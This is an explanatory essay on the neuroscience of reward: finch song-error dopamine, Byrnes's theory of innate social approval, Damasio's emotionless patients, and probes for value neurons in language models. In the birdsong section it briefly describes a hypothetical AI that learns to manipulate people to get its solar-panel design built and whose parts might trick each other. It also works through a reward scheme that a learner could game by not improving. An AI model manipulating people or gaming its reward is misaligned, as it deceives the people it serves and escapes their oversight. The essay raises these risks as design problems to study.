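A male's dopamine response to errors in his song weakens when he sings to a female. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) repeated the distortion experiment with adult males singing alone and to females. They measured the difference in Area X dopamine between clean and distorted syllables, in units of dopamine's normal variation. The difference averaged 7.4 when the males were alone and 3.4 when they sang to a female.

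Dopamine responses to practice errors therefore weakened during courtship but did not disappear. The rises after clean syllables shrank by 64% on average, while the dips after distorted ones shrank by only 27%, a figure that varied widely between recordings. In Area X, dopamine now responded strongly to the female's calls, but mainly when she called during the male's song. Recorded calls from a loudspeaker did not have the same effect.

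Courtship also made thirsty males less interested in water. When alone and silent, they collected water after 78% of the lights that signalled it was available. They did so less often when singing, and least often when singing to a female. The dopamine response to the light shrank too. Like hunger, courtship changes how much an outcome is worth to the bird.

Males also vary their notes less when they sing to a female than when they sing alone. This makes sense if they use solo singing to practice and sing their best version during courtship.

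### A learned standard and an innate rule

A finch's genes can build a brain that memorises a tutor's song and rewards a close match, though they cannot contain the particular song its father sings. Some of the standard is also innate. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016), in *Mind the gap*, studied zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds copied their foster parents' syllables but separated them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches.

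Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose how a brain could turn a memory into an error signal. In their computer model, a network receives the tutor's song and adjusts its connections until it cancels the expected sound. It then responds weakly to the tutor's song but strongly to wrong notes, which it has not learned to cancel. This error signal was good enough to train a simple artificial agent to copy the song by reinforcement learning.

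The version of the model in which inhibitory connections changed best matched recordings from adult finches. This makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that young birds learn this way. Like a language model, the simulated bird gains its knowledge by learning to predict, and reward begins when the bird starts to act on that knowledge.

A designer could copy this arrangement by building in a rule for acquiring a standard instead of the standard itself. But the rule does not distinguish a good tutor from a bad one. The foster-raised finches learned the syllables of the wrong species, and under this rule they would get more reward as they matched those syllables more closely.

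The learner also must not be able to make the standard easier to meet. Byrnes illustrates the danger in *Reward Is Not Enough* with a camper who hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If the bad experience trained every part of his brain to avoid a repeat, he might learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop recognising spiders. Similarly, a finch whose hearing was trained by its song reward could learn to hear bad notes as good ones.

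### Whether song needs its own reward

Byrnes also uses birdsong to argue that different parts of a brain need different rewards. He imagines designing a bird that learns from rewards and has a built-in way to judge its song. Giving more reward for better singing suits the part that learns to sing, but not the part that decides whether to practise or look for food, because a bad singer needs more practice than a good one.

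Suppose that song quality runs from 0 to 1, that a song earns a reward equal to its quality, and that foraging earns 0.5. A beginner that scores 0.2 would give up singing and forage, while an expert that scores 0.9 would practise all day. If a song instead earned 1 minus its quality, the beginner would get 0.8 for practising, but it would get even more for singing worse. Rewarding improvement also fails, because a slow learner would get little reward for practising just when it needed a lot of practice.

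Byrnes's solution is to use two reward signals. The part of the brain that chooses notes gets more reward when the song is better, and the part that chooses activities gets more reward for practising when the song is worse. So he separates the choice of notes from the choice to practise, rather than only separating song from food or mating.

It is hard to combine these signals into one. A designer could reward each song for its quality plus a practice bonus of c × (1 − recent average quality). A bird that always sings at quality q would then earn

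reward per song = q + c(1 − q) = c + (1 − c)q

Practice is worth more to a beginner than to an expert only if c is greater than 1, but then the reward falls as the song improves. With c = 2, a bird whose song stays at 0.2 earns 1.8 per song, while one whose song reaches 0.9 earns 1.1, so a far-sighted bird would do best not to improve. A bird that cared only about the next note would not have this incentive, because the bonus is the same whichever note it chooses.

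The experiments support part of Byrnes's proposal. Roeser and colleagues found song-error signals in all 19 recordings from Area X, but in only 2 of 9 from another part of the striatum, the region of the basal ganglia that includes Area X. Signals about water reached both areas, so the separation was incomplete. Qi found that birds with blocked dopamine receptors sang as much as before, which suggests that the signal for choosing notes does not control the decision to practise.

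None of these experiments tested whether practice is more rewarding for a bad singer. Qi lists finding the brain region that motivates singing as a task for future research. Young finches may also have an innate urge to sing that doesn't depend on learned rewards. Byrnes acknowledges that some researchers explain behaviour without this kind of reward learning, though he disagrees with them.

He extends the argument to an AI system designing a solar panel. If the same reward trained its plans and its words, the system might learn to manipulate people to get the panel built. He would use a separate reward for clear and honest communication to train the part that chooses words, but he has no specific plan for this and warns that the parts might try to trick each other. A finch can check its notes against a stored song, but a reward for honesty has the problem that some lies go undetected.

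### From birdsong to pride

The essay in Asterisk suggests that pride works similarly in people, with a learned pattern of thought setting off an old, built-in reward. John Pearson, one of the Duke researchers, says that the findings "translate across species" because mice, monkeys and people have the same brain regions and chemicals. This shared anatomy makes a similar mechanism plausible in people, but it is only indirect evidence. In a 2023 press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Gadagkar treated it as an open question whether these systems help people learn to speak or play an instrument.

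The human evidence is mostly about mistakes. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief signal when people make errors, including errors in speech and musical performance. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes a theory that a dip in dopamine causes this signal. But the electrodes do not measure dopamine, and a response to errors is little evidence of how success feels.

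Pride can also last for years, whereas the finches' dopamine neurons respond within a tenth of a second. People are often proud of things that others admire, while the young finches at Duke practised alone. If Berridge and Robinson are right that dopamine does not produce pleasure, the signal may not feel good to the finch.

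## Social approval: how a genome could reward something that must be learned

Most people want others to think well of them, and it is hard to see how genes could produce that desire. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution had done it (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

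Smell is easy to reward because a sensor in the nose detects a chemical, and genes could contain instructions for connecting that sensor to dopamine neurons. No sensor detects good standing among one's peers. To tell what her colleagues think of her, a person has to combine faces, tones of voice, remarks and memories, which takes a large part of the brain. Yet Sutskever believes social desires evolved quickly and recently, and he points out that even people with serious mental and emotional problems tend to have them.

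He guessed that evolution might have made activity at a particular location in the brain rewarding, whatever that activity represented, then explained why this was probably wrong. He based the guess on the layout of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Neurons there connect mostly to their neighbours, so neurons that do the same job end up together in a region, and each region lies in about the same place in different people. But surgeons sometimes remove half of a child's brain, and the regions that would normally occupy the missing half then develop in the other. Patel made a similar point about people born blind, in whom another sense takes over the visual part of the cortex.

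These cases are strong evidence against a fixed location in the cortex. They don't rule out a fixed location deeper in the brain, because the operation spares the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

### Learned concepts and innate reactions

Steve Byrnes, who proposed the two rewards for birdsong, had been stuck on the same puzzle since 2019. He published an answer, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in 2024 and revised it in a 2026 preprint with the same title. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, later told Patel that Byrnes essentially had an answer to Sutskever's question, but Marblestone also called the theory very speculative (*AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*).

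Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with almost no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains hunger neurons and rules that evolution fixed. It produces rewards and innate reactions such as flinching.

The steering subsystem has its own simple senses. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, can respond to a face or to a small dark shape that scuttles, without help from the cortex. Such detectors make mistakes. A spider detector can respond to a harmless centipede and may miss a venomous spider that keeps still.

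These innate reactions are hard to connect to learned concepts. The neurons that come to represent "spider" or "a colleague who admires me" differ from one brain to another, so no gene can specify them in advance. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes compares the contents of the cortex to a vast list of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823".

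Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls thought assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict a single innate reaction, such as a flinch, a laugh or goosebumps. The reaction then shows whether the prediction was right. Connections from neurons that improved the prediction survive, and the others weaken. Eventually the assessor responds to whichever neurons represent spiders in that brain. According to Asterisk, Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of thought assessors.

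A thought assessor would therefore learn much as a language model does in pretraining, because the correct answer arrives a moment after the prediction and nobody has to label it. Unlike a language model's prediction, an assessor's prediction can itself set off the reaction it predicts, so a learned concept can trigger an innate reward.

An older computer model shows how simple cues could lead to more abstract concepts. The model, built by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) and described in Asterisk, started with a detector for events in which one object makes another move, and labelled the likely movers as hands. Using an innate face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it could then work out where people were looking.

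### Fear of an unseen spider

Suppose a thought assessor adds up the weights of the active concepts. When a person sees a spider, two concepts are active, "dark moving shape" and "spider", and both weights start at 0. The person flinches, which counts as 1. The prediction was 0, so the error is 1, and each weight rises by a quarter of the error to 0.25. At the next sighting, the prediction is 0.5, the error is 0.5, and each weight rises to 0.375. After many sightings, both weights are close to 0.5.

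Now a friend mentions that there is a spider on the person's back. The innate detector does not respond because no dark shape is in view, but the concept "spider" is active, so the assessor predicts about half a flinch and the person feels afraid.

This fear should fade, because each mention of a spider without a sighting would produce an error of −0.5. Byrnes proposes that the assessor learns only when the person is attending to what is in front of them, so remembering or imagining a spider uses the assessor without correcting it. Attention also helps the assessor learn the right link. When the innate detector responds to a spider, it draws the person's eyes and thoughts to the spider, so the fear does not attach to whatever they were daydreaming about.

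An ordinary value function could not do the same job for long. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes considers a system whose reward function detects only visible spiders. At first, a hidden spider might have a value of −1 because it resembles a visible one. But the reward while it stays hidden is 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the value moves to −0.9, then −0.81, and after 22 updates less than a tenth of the original value remains. Like the camper in Byrnes's earlier example, the system learns that closing its eyes solves the problem. If the thought assessor is part of the reward function, however, a hidden spider continues to produce a real negative reward.

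### How eye contact could make approval rewarding

Byrnes explains social rewards with the same parts. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch turn on a signal that another person is present, and thought assessors also turn it on when one only thinks of someone. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings then settle into a pattern that fits the other person. An assessor that has learned which patterns accompany one's own stress therefore responds to a friend's stress too, and the presence signal marks that stress as someone else's.

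The reward also depends on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes ties to a brief jump in physiological arousal. In simplified form:

reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose a neighbour and a boss are both friends (friendliness 1) and both look displeased (−2). If arousal is 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the boss, the rewards are −2 and −6. If the neighbour becomes an enemy, friendliness changes to −1 and the same displeasure gives a reward of +2.

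So far, the formula rewards other people's welfare but not their good opinion of oneself. Byrnes argues that eye contact adds a reward for approval. People react strongly when somebody looks them in the eye, and the person looking is almost always thinking about them. The circuit is therefore most active when the pleasure or displeasure it detects is about oneself. A child whose mother looks at her and smiles would learn to want her mother to be pleased with her in particular. Hearing somebody call her name would have a similar effect.

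Byrnes gives the rewards different names according to the situation, although he attributes them all to one circuit.

| | The other person's thoughts are elsewhere | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval reward: wanting them to be pleased with oneself |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight |

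If one circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval, people who have a lot of one should have a lot of the other. Byrnes thinks they often do not. He suggests that some people hardly react to a voice across the room but react strongly to eye contact, so they mostly learn to seek approval. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory is then consistent with either a strong or a weak link between the two traits.

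Sympathy reward has a flaw that resembles specification gaming. A person who sees a friend suffering can stop the unpleasant feeling by helping or by looking away. Byrnes lists other ways to avoid it, such as deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, is hardly a person, or is doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention than that people look away, and he partly credits approval reward, because people admire compassion.

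The two rewards can also conflict. Sympathy alone would favour slipping an effective antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. The friend would be furious if they found out, so approval reward discourages it.

### From approval to pride

Thoughts can set off these rewards when nobody else is present. Someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels the pleasure at that moment. Imagining a compliment also produces a reward, though a weaker one. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that many people briefly picture how they look to others thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that the small rewards they get from this are part of what they call pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little of this pride whenever he puts on a pair.

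This account differs from the birdsong account of pride, in which a learner compares its performance with a stored standard. An imagined audience and a private standard are hard to tell apart in people, because most private standards come from somebody the person admires. UCSB's *Pride*, a page from the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes a third theory, from evolutionary psychology, in which the mind estimates how much other people will value an act and delivers the estimate as a feeling. This would have helped our foraging ancestors weigh the direct benefit of an act against its effect on others' willingness to help them. The evolutionary theory and the imagined-audience account both predict that people will be proudest of what their own group admires. They differ over whether evolution built a mechanism for making that estimate or a simpler reward that spreads through learning.

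Approval reward specifies almost nothing about a society's standards. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds because they care more about the older teenagers' opinions. Depending on whom a person admires, the same reward can encourage honesty, ruthlessness or skateboarding. It can also encourage flattery, lying and taking credit for other people's work. Similarly, a young finch with a poor tutor can learn a poor song.

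One reader objected that approval reward explains why people follow norms but not why they punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if everyone already understands that punishing liars shows that you value honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse, such as a sister who argues for sushi when they want pizza. Everyone learns from this that anger shows what a person values, and people can then show anger to impress somebody who shares the value. The reader found this plausible but noted that Byrnes still had to explain how a person moves from friend to enemy.

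### Evidence for innate social circuits

Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the thought assessors. He feels fairly good about the roles of attention and of reading other people's feelings, and calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The parts of his theory he is more confident about generally have stronger experimental support.

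In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Fei Chen and colleagues measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from the whole mouse brain and mapped where each type of cell was. They found a great diversity of cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus, where identifying most types required a combination of at least three marker genes. Marblestone takes this diversity as evidence for Byrnes's view, because a collection of specific innate rules should need more kinds of cell than a general learning system. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which could require many kinds of cell even if Byrnes is wrong.

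Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the situation is otherwise safe, and that a thought assessor later extends this from tickling to jokes. Tickling rats provides evidence about this reaction. When tickled, they make calls at around 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. *Rat tickling*, a systematic review, found that tickled rats made more of these calls than control rats in 15 of the 16 experiments that measured them. In the sixteenth, the researchers tickled the rats right after an injection, when they may not have felt safe.

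In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) recorded from the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, in rats. Some neurons there became much more active during tickling and play, and conditions that made the rats anxious suppressed them. When the researchers silenced the part of the region containing these neurons, the rats became less ticklish and played less. This is good evidence for an innate midbrain circuit that behaves roughly as Byrnes's theory requires. However, he expects the circuit that detects danger and safety to be in the hypothalamus, and the experiment did not test whether anything learns to predict laughter.

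In experiments Byrnes cites, rats also freed other rats from a restraint, but only those they were friendly towards. He concedes that rats may simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require them to read its feelings.

### Company as a need in mice

The most detailed evidence about a social drive comes from Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. They separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then watched each reunited pair for ten minutes. The mice spent more time interacting after longer separations, though the effect stopped growing after five days. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need. All six strains tested showed the effect, but its strength varied a great deal.

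The researchers recorded from a small part of the hypothalamus and found one group of neurons that was active when a mouse was alone and another that was active when it was reunited with a companion. The isolation neurons stopped firing when the companion arrived and started again when it left. In the most sociable strain, the isolation neurons were more active in mice that later interacted more.

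To test whether the isolation neurons cause the need for company, Liu and colleagues activated them with light in mice that had been living in a group. The mice sought more contact. Activating the neurons before a meeting also increased contact, and longer activation increased it more, so in this respect the need resembles hunger more than thirst. The mice avoided the chamber in which the light came on, which suggests the activity is unpleasant. Silencing the neurons reduced contact after isolation.

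Activating the reunion neurons had the opposite effects. Isolated mice sought less contact and preferred the chamber where the activation took place. But silencing these neurons during a reunion did not make the mice interact longer, so something else may also satisfy the need.

These mice behave as if company were another of the regulated variables in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, and they seem to sense it through touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days were as eager for contact as mice that had lived alone, and blind mice reacted much like sighted ones. Drugs or genetic changes that interfered with touch, however, altered the mice's response to reunion.

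The researchers then let mice choose between a bare tunnel and one lined with soft cloth. After a day alone, the mice preferred the cloth tunnel. Thirty trips through it reduced their interest in company, but thirty trips through the bare tunnel did not. In a recording of 42 neurons, the cloth suppressed more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons. Cloth is thus a partial substitute for company.

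Most of these tests used 6 to 12 mice, all female, and a less sociable strain showed no preference for cloth. More importantly, the experiments measured a need for company, which a mouse can satisfy by touch, rather than a desire for approval. Byrnes attributes loneliness to a separate circuit. He says the neurons that are supposed to distinguish friends from enemies are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science". He suggests looking for the neurons that signal another person's presence by starting from an innate face detector in the brainstem, tracing its connections and testing the targets one by one. Marblestone doubts that a graduate student would know which experiment to do next.

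### Explanations without an approval circuit

Approval might instead become rewarding by association. A baby sees smiles while it is being fed and held, so smiles could gain value the way a tone does when it predicts food. If food worth 1 follows eight smiles out of ten, the value of a smile approaches 0.8. If the food then stops and the learning rate is 0.1, 20 more smiles reduce that value to about 0.1. This account could still explain why adults enjoy praise from people who will never feed them, because approval continues to bring them help, jobs and friends.

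Food is unlikely to be the only source of approval's value. Liu and colleagues took the idea for their tunnels from Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a soft cloth model of a mother rather than a wire one, even when the wire one supplied the milk. Approval could still gain its value from touch and comfort. USC's *How the brain learns to care* reports that psychologists there could condition empathy through emotional rewards. This shows that learning can change how much people care about others, but not whether learning alone could make them care.

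Byrnes accepts some of this. In his theory, someone who brings food to a hungry person becomes more of a friend to that person. He favors innate differences over childhood experience as the explanation for why some adults want approval more than others, because heredity studies point that way. But an inherited difference in how pleasant touch feels could produce the same pattern through association.

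There is a similar disagreement about norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the prevailing view that people inherit mental mechanisms and motives specialised for rules, and argues that an account based on cultural evolution fits the evidence better. Byrnes's approval reward contains no rules, so it conflicts less with Heyes's account than an inherited psychology of rules would. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history and so helped norms to spread. Approval could have this effect whether people find it rewarding innately or learn to.

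In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that the brain learns to predict its own rewards, and that these predictions carry over to another person's pain because it resembles one's own, so empathy needs no dedicated circuit. A commenter on Millidge's post objects that the brain would unlearn such predictions. Suppose that seeing someone else eat chocolate makes the brain predict a reward of 0.6. If no chocolate follows, then with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction drops to about 0.07 after 20 occasions. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes adds that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

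Byrnes's own theory would face the same objection if his thought assessors learned all the time. But in his theory, the assessor that detects other people's feelings learns only while a person is attending to their own body, so nothing corrects it when it responds to a friend. His disagreement with Millidge therefore depends largely on whether the brain switches learning on and off in this way, and Byrnes is less sure of that than of the assessors themselves.

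### One reward or many teaching signals

The brain may not have a single reward function. Berridge and Robinson reject the idea that dopamine is a teaching signal. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the brain region that learns associations. Marblestone suspects that evolution built different training signals for different brain areas and stages of development, and says nobody knows what signal trains the cortex. Sutskever calls people "semi-RL agents" because they pursue one reward until they tire of it, then pursue another.

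Thought assessors could work in a brain with many teaching signals, since each assessor learns from its own reaction. But the account of approval must also explain how the prospect of a compliment competes with a meal or a nap when a person decides what to do. The brain could add up their rewards, or one need could directly suppress another. Liu and colleagues found an example of direct suppression. When they stimulated the connection from the isolation neurons to a region that controls appetite, mice ate less, but they did not seek more company or avoid the place where they had been stimulated.

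## Loss of emotion in people, and what text prediction may leave out

Some people with brain damage score normally on intelligence tests but struggle to make even small decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described several of them in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Discover's *Thinking Faster* retells the case of a man whom Damasio asked to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each. Patients like him could still speak well, follow the logic of a problem and learn new things, but their marriages broke up and their careers dwindled to odd jobs and disability payments.

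Damasio's theory began with a patient he called Elliot, who had been an intelligent and successful professional, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio’s Descartes’ Error*. The damage in such cases affects the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. Damasio proposed that experience links options to bodily reactions, called somatic markers. When someone reconsiders an option that went badly before, they feel a trace of the earlier unpleasant reaction and can quickly reject the option. On this account, the man with the two dates could think of reasons but had no feeling that made one reason count for more than another.

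### The Iowa gambling task

The patients' problem was obvious in daily life, but no laboratory test could detect it. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game to detect it. Players start with $2,000 and try to make as much money as possible by drawing 100 cards from four decks (described in the review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*). Every card wins money, but some also lose money. Players can learn which decks are good only by drawing from them.

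| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who draws only from A and B loses $2,500 over the game, and one who draws only from C and D gains $2,500. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients preferred A and B throughout. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were guided only by immediate prospects.

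The first eight cards of deck B carry no loss. If a learner's value function starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, these eight wins raise the value of deck B to about 57, compared with 28 for eight wins from deck D. The ninth card brings a net loss of $1,150, and this single prediction error lowers the value of deck B to about −64. A patient who keeps drawing from deck B behaves as if the error had not changed the stored value.

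A follow-up experiment, *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, measured tiny changes in sweating while 7 patients and 12 healthy people played. The patients lacked the reaction that healthy players developed before choosing a card. A value function would act at this point, before the player has won or lost anything. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues suggest that the patients lack signals that would serve as "value markers" for good and bad choices.

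### Disputes over the gambling task

Healthy players may not need emotion to find the good decks. Bechara and colleagues had asked players open-ended questions about what they knew and felt. Tiago Maia and James McClelland considered these questions too vague. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes their more precise questionnaire, which asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating, and say what they expected to win and lose. Maia and McClelland argued that players can learn early in the game which decks are good. The sweating could then be a sign of worry about a deck the player already knows is bad.

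However, conscious knowledge doesn't explain the patients' choices. Bechara and colleagues note that such patients may know what their actions will lead to and still fail to act on that knowledge.

Another explanation is that the patients have trouble changing their minds. Deck B looks like the best deck until its large loss comes up, so a player has to give up an early preference. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out that people with damage to this region struggle with such reversals, which could explain their results. This explains the card game well but not the half-hour spent on two appointment dates, since the man had no earlier preference to give up.

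Healthy players also differ widely in their strategies, and it is unclear whether their emotions come before or after their choices, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*. Defenders of the theory reply that none of these objections is fatal, and that critics wrongly assume somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning.

The weakest part of Damasio's theory is probably the role of the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, argues that bodily reactions play no important part in producing emotions. In Damasio's account, a squirrel sees a cat, feels a jolt in its body and then runs. But its brain must recognise the cat as a threat before it can produce the jolt, so it is unclear why the decision to run should wait for feedback from the body. This objection matters less for a comparison with machines, because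 a brain could use a value signal that never leaves the brain, as Damasio himself allowed.

There is some evidence that ordinary experience cannot make up for the damage. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One recovered very well and reached the usual early childhood milestones, but by age nine he lacked motivation and had little contact with other children. However, the damage may have impaired his ability to learn from experience, and the study covered only two people.

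### Sutskever's argument

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution has hardcoded.

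He used chess to explain what a value function is for. A player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong before the game ends. Reward-based training for reasoning often gives a language model no such early signal. The model may take thousands of steps to produce an answer, and the simplest method then applies that answer's score equally to every step.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, but a mistake at step 100 cuts this to 10%, and the model fails at step 1,000. The simple method discourages all 1,000 steps, including the 99 good ones before the mistake. A value function that tracked the chance of success would produce an error of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 at step 100.

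Sutskever thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. People inherited most of them from earlier mammals, and they still work fairly well in the modern world. But they can fail when conditions change. His example is hunger, which is a poor guide for people who have plenty of food.

The patients are better evidence that learned values matter than that built-in rewards do. Their damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the part of the brain that learns. It spared the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he places the innate rewards. A patient could presumably still enjoy a meal, but he seems to have lost the ability to use past rewards to judge an option in advance. Sutskever's phrase about a hardcoded value function combines learned values with built-in rewards.

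It's also unclear how much emotion the man in Sutskever's story had lost. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, doubts that anyone could function at all without emotion, and notes that the injury may also have damaged the man's thinking.

Sutskever made concessions that weaken the argument considerably. When Patel asked whether pretraining might already supply something like a value function, Sutskever said it could, though this was not completely obvious. He also said that a system without a value function can do anything that a system with one can, only more slowly.

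The second concession fits a system in training, which can make up for poor feedback with more attempts. It does not fit the patients, most of whom had decades of normal experience before the injury and still could not decide afterwards. If lost values were the cause, then people need their values to make each decision as well as to learn. A language model may differ, because its training can build good choices directly into its policy, which then works without a separate estimate of value.

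### Value neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate inside language models. Each layer of a model passes a long list of numbers to the next layer, and they call each position in this list a neuron. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer would be correct. When they removed the probe's least important inputs, leaving fewer than 1% of the neurons, its predictions barely got worse. They call the remaining neurons value neurons.

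The probe had some success even before the model began to answer. The researchers measured how often it rated a question that the model went on to get right above one that it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. But question length alone scored 0.62, and it did better than the value neurons in the smallest model, so some of the signal before the answer may reflect little more than how hard a question looks. By the end of an answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

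The researchers also looked for neurons that signal prediction errors, which they call dopamine neurons. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 20% of these attempts succeeded before a paragraph and 70% after it, the paragraph had an error of about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict the errors, again from a small share of the neurons. The correlation between its predictions and the errors was modest, averaging 0.28 across the layers of one model, even though the researchers counted only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points.

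Even so, the second probe was useful. The researchers had three models write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one that the probe rated highest. The models then solved an average of 72% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 66% when the paragraphs were picked at random.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model. The effect depended heavily on the type of question.

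| Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall, first set | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, second set | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The researchers repeated the test on the competition problems in three more layers, and accuracy averaged 20% across all four layers. Accuracy was about 75% when they instead zeroed the same number of random neurons, or neurons that a similar probe had picked out for predicting the next token.

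This model kept its facts and lost its ability to solve problems, as Damasio's patients did, but unlike them it could no longer follow the logic of a problem. A long calculation also has many more places to go wrong than a one-line factual answer, so almost any damage that slightly disrupts each step would hurt reasoning more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons may overlap with neurons that simply carry very large numbers. They refer to "causal evidence" in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call these experiments preliminary and inconclusive. They thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but do not give its results.

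### Whether prediction supplies a value function

Xu and colleagues report the result most relevant to Sutskever's first concession. They compared a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning with two versions that other developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. Roughly 44% of the top value neurons in the original model were also top value neurons in each later version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Much of the information about success was apparently present before the training with rewards.

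Xu and colleagues motivate their search with a formula from reinforcement learning. In an idealised agent that balances reward against keeping its options open,

ln p(action) = (Q(action) − V) / τ

where p is the probability of choosing the action, Q is the action's value, V is the value of the situation, and τ (tau) sets how random the choices are. A good policy therefore contains information about value. But it need not contain V itself. If τ is 1 and the agent chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their values differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding 10 to both values also adds 10 to V and leaves the choices exactly as they were. The agent's behaviour shows which action is better without showing whether the situation is good or hopeless.

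Text prediction gives a model a more direct reason to track success. A writer who has made a mistake in a proof is likely to get stuck or go back and correct it, so a model that detects the mistake can better predict what comes next. The model could therefore learn, without any reward, to estimate whether a solution is going well.

This estimate covers only part of what the patients lost. The value neurons predict whether an answer will match an answer key, but a choice between two appointment dates has no answer key. It depends on caring about something, such as getting home early or avoiding the rain. Xu and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks because their method needs a clear measure of success.

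Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing preferences. They asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do different tasks. The models gave high ratings to explaining computer code and low ratings to counting to a billion. In separate sessions, the models chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Telling a model that a task was futile made it much less likely to choose the task and reduced the quality of its work.

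These ratings predict choices, so they are not random. A model could produce the same pattern by imitating people, who also write about coding with more enthusiasm than about counting. Such imitation might be enough for making decisions. But all five models had been post-trained, so the experiment can't show that their preferences came from text prediction.

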